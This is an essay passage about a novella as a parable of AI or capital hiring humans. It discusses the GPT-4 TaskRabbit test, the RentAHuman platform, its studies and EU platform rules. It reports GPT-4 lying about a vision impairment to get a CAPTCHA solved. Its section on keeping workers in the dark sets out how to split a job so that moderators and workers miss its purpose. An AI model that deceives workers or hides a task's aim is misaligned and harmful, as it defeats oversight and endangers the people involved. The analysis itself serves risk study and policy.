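In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Nick Land wrote that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to assemble itself from "its enemy's resources", the enemy being humanity. In his account, firms compete by automating, the profits pay for better machines, and each round leaves people with less say over the next. Nobody has to build a particular program and lose control of it for this to happen. Land regards the circuit as already a kind of intelligence,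 since it tries things out, responds to prices and abandons whatever fails.

The part about the future can also be read in a milder way, without time travel. Land and his colleagues at the University of Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps make itself real. For example, if enough investors believe that machine intelligence is coming and will be worth a fortune, they will pay for the chips and engineers that bring it about.

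Tarnmoor sees this idea in the novella, but mentions it only in a footnote to his sample of Mammon's babble. The babble reminds him of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, with Land in place of Vico, the Italian philosopher whose theory of historical cycles Joyce used. In Tarnmoor's summary in Athwart, a machine from the future uses the upheavals of capitalism to "bookstrap itself into existence" (presumably a slip for "bootstrap").

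The story supports Land's version better than Yudkowsky's. In the opening that Loftus quotes, corporations are living things and a god is coming that "will commodify us". The demon is also named after wealth. The ancient codex fits Land's version too. Land dates the start of his process to the Renaissance, and Tarnmoor's reading moves it back to cuneiform.

The case that the story depicts a single AI buying labour rests mainly on the experiment, which an inhuman client arranged through an app. The experiment only partly matches Yudkowsky's chapter, because his AI needs someone to do manual work for an afternoon and has no reason to improve that person, whereas the narrator gains new senses. The story therefore works best as a parable about markets, although the way the narrator gets his jobs would suit either a market or a single AI.

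No prominent work on AI safety seems to have used the story as a parable, although a forum post or tweet could easily have escaped notice. Safety activists have warned, independently of the story, that an AI with no body could pay people to act for it. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, a short item about a website where AI programs can hire people, called RentAHuman, mentions these warnings. It ends with the hope that none of the site's advertisements ask anyone to "synthesize viral DNA", which is similar to Yudkowsky's example.

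### How to keep workers in the dark

The method has the same few steps whatever the client is. The client splits a job into small tasks and describes each one so that it looks harmless by itself. The pay is enough reason for a worker to do the task, so the client doesn't have to give another. The results go only to the client, and no worker sees the whole job.

An Iranian lawyer gives a realistic example in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). A client tells an AI to find out everything it can about someone's daily routine. The AI pays one worker to note when a person leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon and a third to see which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers has agreed to follow anyone, but the client now knows where the target lives, works and sleeps. The lawyer adds that the AI's owner may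 not have foreseen these errands. An AI with a broad goal can write an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw, and criminal law usually depends on what somebody intended or knew.

A moderator who checks advertisements one at a time would pass all three. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the world, calls for filters that check combinations of steps that look harmless individually. Such a filter would first have to connect the three advertisements, which would be difficult if the client had used three accounts.

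Workers are much less likely to recognise what a job is for if the AI disguises it well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI hires 12 workers and each has a 2% chance of recognising the purpose. The chance that all 12 miss it is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78%. If each worker has a 20% chance of recognising it, the chance that all 12 miss it is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%.

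Splitting the job further doesn't automatically help. If 100 workers each have a 2% chance of catching on, the chance that nobody does falls to 13%. To get back to 78%, the client would have to make the pieces look harmless enough to reduce each worker's chance to about 0.24%. That chance has to fall about as fast as the number of workers grows.

The calculation assumes that whether one worker recognises the purpose doesn't affect whether another does. This would often be false for real workers. Twelve people with the same background who read nearly identical instructions will tend to all see the purpose or all miss it. If they always did, and each had a 20% chance of seeing it, the chance that nobody sees it would be 80% instead of 7%. But workers who compare notes on a forum may work out something that none of them could have recognised alone, so a client with something to hide would want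 to keep them from meeting.

Workers who recognise a job's purpose may also choose not to raise an alarm. If half of them keep quiet and take the money, a 20% chance of recognition becomes a 10% chance of an alarm, and the client gets away with it 28% of the time. Others may understand the purpose only after they have finished the job.

### The author's doubts and the GPT-4 test

Zero HP Lovecraft did not think that machines were close to doing any of this. "All the AI I've encountered is terrible and not close to human performance," he told Countere, in an undated interview after his book came out in November 2021. He said nobody needed to worry about technology "phasing humans out" until there was a paradigm shift. He was also unsure that there would be enough clever people to reach what he called "the techno-capital takeoff". The phrase is in Land's style, so he seems to have accepted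 Land's picture but doubted the timetable.

The remark soon became outdated. It reasonably described the chatbots that most people had used by then, but the paradigm shift he was waiting for had probably already happened. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and later built GPT-4 on the same basic design.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The model got a worker on the errand app TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

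The model had a great deal of human help. A researcher operated the browser for it, passed on its messages and steered it towards TaskRabbit. The evaluators found that the early version they tested was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself unaided. But the model generated the excuse itself, after reasoning that it should not reveal what it was. The worker had guessed correctly but accepted a simple lie. The story's narrator doesn't need even a lie, since his clients pay him without explaining anything.

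### RentAHuman

By 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software, could hire people without a researcher operating them. Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in February of that year so that agents could do this. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he describes the business as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An API endpoint is an address where one program sends a request to another and gets back a result, so Liteplo is offering a way for software to send requests to people.

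An agent can search RentAHuman for workers by skill, place and price, advertise a task and choose an applicant. According to its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, the company holds the money in escrow until the client has reviewed the proof and approved the work. This is less automatic than the story's smart contracts and less favourable to the worker, who depends on the client's approval.

Many of the early jobs were stunts. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Another advertisement was for collecting a registered package from a post office. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention, which detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

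Most of the site's clients seem to be people. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* describes how, within a week of the launch, job seekers had overrun the board meant for AI agents and were advertising themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 advertisements visible on 20 February. Clients had posted 204 of them through the ordinary website and 99, about a third, through channels meant for software. The number posted by AI agents could be higher or lower than 99, because a program can operate a web browser and a person can use the software channels.

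In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined a larger but incomplete set from 31 May. Removing spam and people offering their own services left 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. The client was labelled human in 676 of these listings and an agent or bot in only 71 from RentAHuman, under only 19 names. The labels come from the users or the platform, so they don't prove who wrote a task. In February they were useless, since 300 of the 303 advertisements had a human label, including every one that came through a software channel.

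Nobody outside the company seems to know how many tasks workers have completed. The homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no total for finished jobs. In February, clients had marked 37 advertisements as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. Clients had filled very few of the available places, though Mehta and Deshkumar's figures are inconsistent. One table gives 0.8%, while the counts in their text imply about 2.4%. By the end of May, clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, though YeckehZaare warns against treating these as failed or rejected work.

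Even the number of jobs on offer is easy to exaggerate. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements. The count on the homepage was 12,049 when Mehta and Deshkumar visited, which matched the total number of places for workers in the 303 advertisements they studied. So one client's advertisement for 500 people to follow a social media account seems to have been counted as 500 jobs.

JURIST says the agents usually work for a company or a developer who connected them to the site. Mehta and Deshkumar found good evidence of automation but none that settles whether an AI chose its own aims. One account posted 20 advertisements with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another client asked for results to be sent to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so a worker elsewhere could not have delivered them.

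A few of the jobs would fit into the novella with little change. One, from an agent called Clawdia, was to bring a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. An automated system posted seven advertisements for people to telephone a public library and report what they learned to another program. An agent called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body," and received 31 applications.

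Other advertisements were clearly suspect. Clients wanted bulk Gmail accounts, someone to take another person's job interviews for $60 an hour, and someone to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, mostly based on keywords, that would have flagged 52 advertisements with only one false alarm. The rules work because these clients said what they wanted. They would not catch the lawyer's three errands, because each advertisement is innocent unless combined with the others.

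Workers also have to reveal more about themselves than those hiring them do. YeckehZaare found that almost a third of the listings (241 of 779) asked workers to prove their identity. Physical tasks appeared in 75% of the listings labelled as from agents or bots and 45% of those labelled human, as one would expect if software hires people mainly for work that needs a body. But research fieldwork made up a large share of the agent listings, and he treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a later study.

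RentAHuman therefore confirms the practical part of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI can find, instruct and pay a stranger, who may not know that the client is a program. Neither study found an AI with a hidden plan of its own, and the abusive jobs with a clear purpose look like ordinary human fraud.

### Why the parable may prove too much

Hiding the purpose of a job from the people doing it doesn't require a superintelligence, and human employers have long done it. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium, and most learned what the work was for only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on him at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said that men had hired them to play pranks for a television show.

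These cases make the method more credible, but they also show that people can use it without a machine. In each case, people at the centre knew the purpose. Scientists and generals knew what Oak Ridge was making, and any of them could have talked. If an AI divides up the work, there may be no human who knows the purpose. JURIST points out that an AI can also write hundreds of errands in the time a person needs to write one email.

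Payments are a more practical obstacle because they can be traced. RentAHuman began by paying in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, but in July JURIST's lawyer found that it used cards and bank transfers. According to the site, its jobs were also not available in Iran, so it can screen users when it has to. Police could trace a payment to the account's owner, which should deter human criminals. Tracing may not help in time if an AI has gone beyond its instructions, because nobody would look until something had gone wrong, and the payments would lead to a developer who knows little more than the workers.

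Robots could eventually replace the paid workers, just as Yudkowsky's AI no longer relies on people once it has better tools. That would make the story dated, but it would hardly be reassuring, because a robot courier would not become suspicious and call the police. For now, people are already almost everywhere, and they can open a door or talk to a receptionist without special equipment.

### What a platform has to tell its workers

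EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires platforms to tell workers when automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms must explain what data they collect, what kinds of decisions the systems make and which factors count most. Workers can demand an explanation when a system affects their pay or access to jobs, and only a human can decide to suspend or close an account. Platforms must also give the authorities basic information, such as how many people work through them and on what terms.

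These rules would help a driver find out why the app has stopped offering him jobs, but they don't require a platform to reveal the client's purpose or say whether the client is a program. They also may not cover every site like RentAHuman, because the directive applies to platforms that organise work, not to those that only display advertisements. A site that holds the payments but lets clients choose the workers could arguably be either.

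Under a separate EU law, the AI Act, people should know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That disclosure would have answered the TaskRabbit worker's question, but it would not tell a courier what was in an unmarked package.
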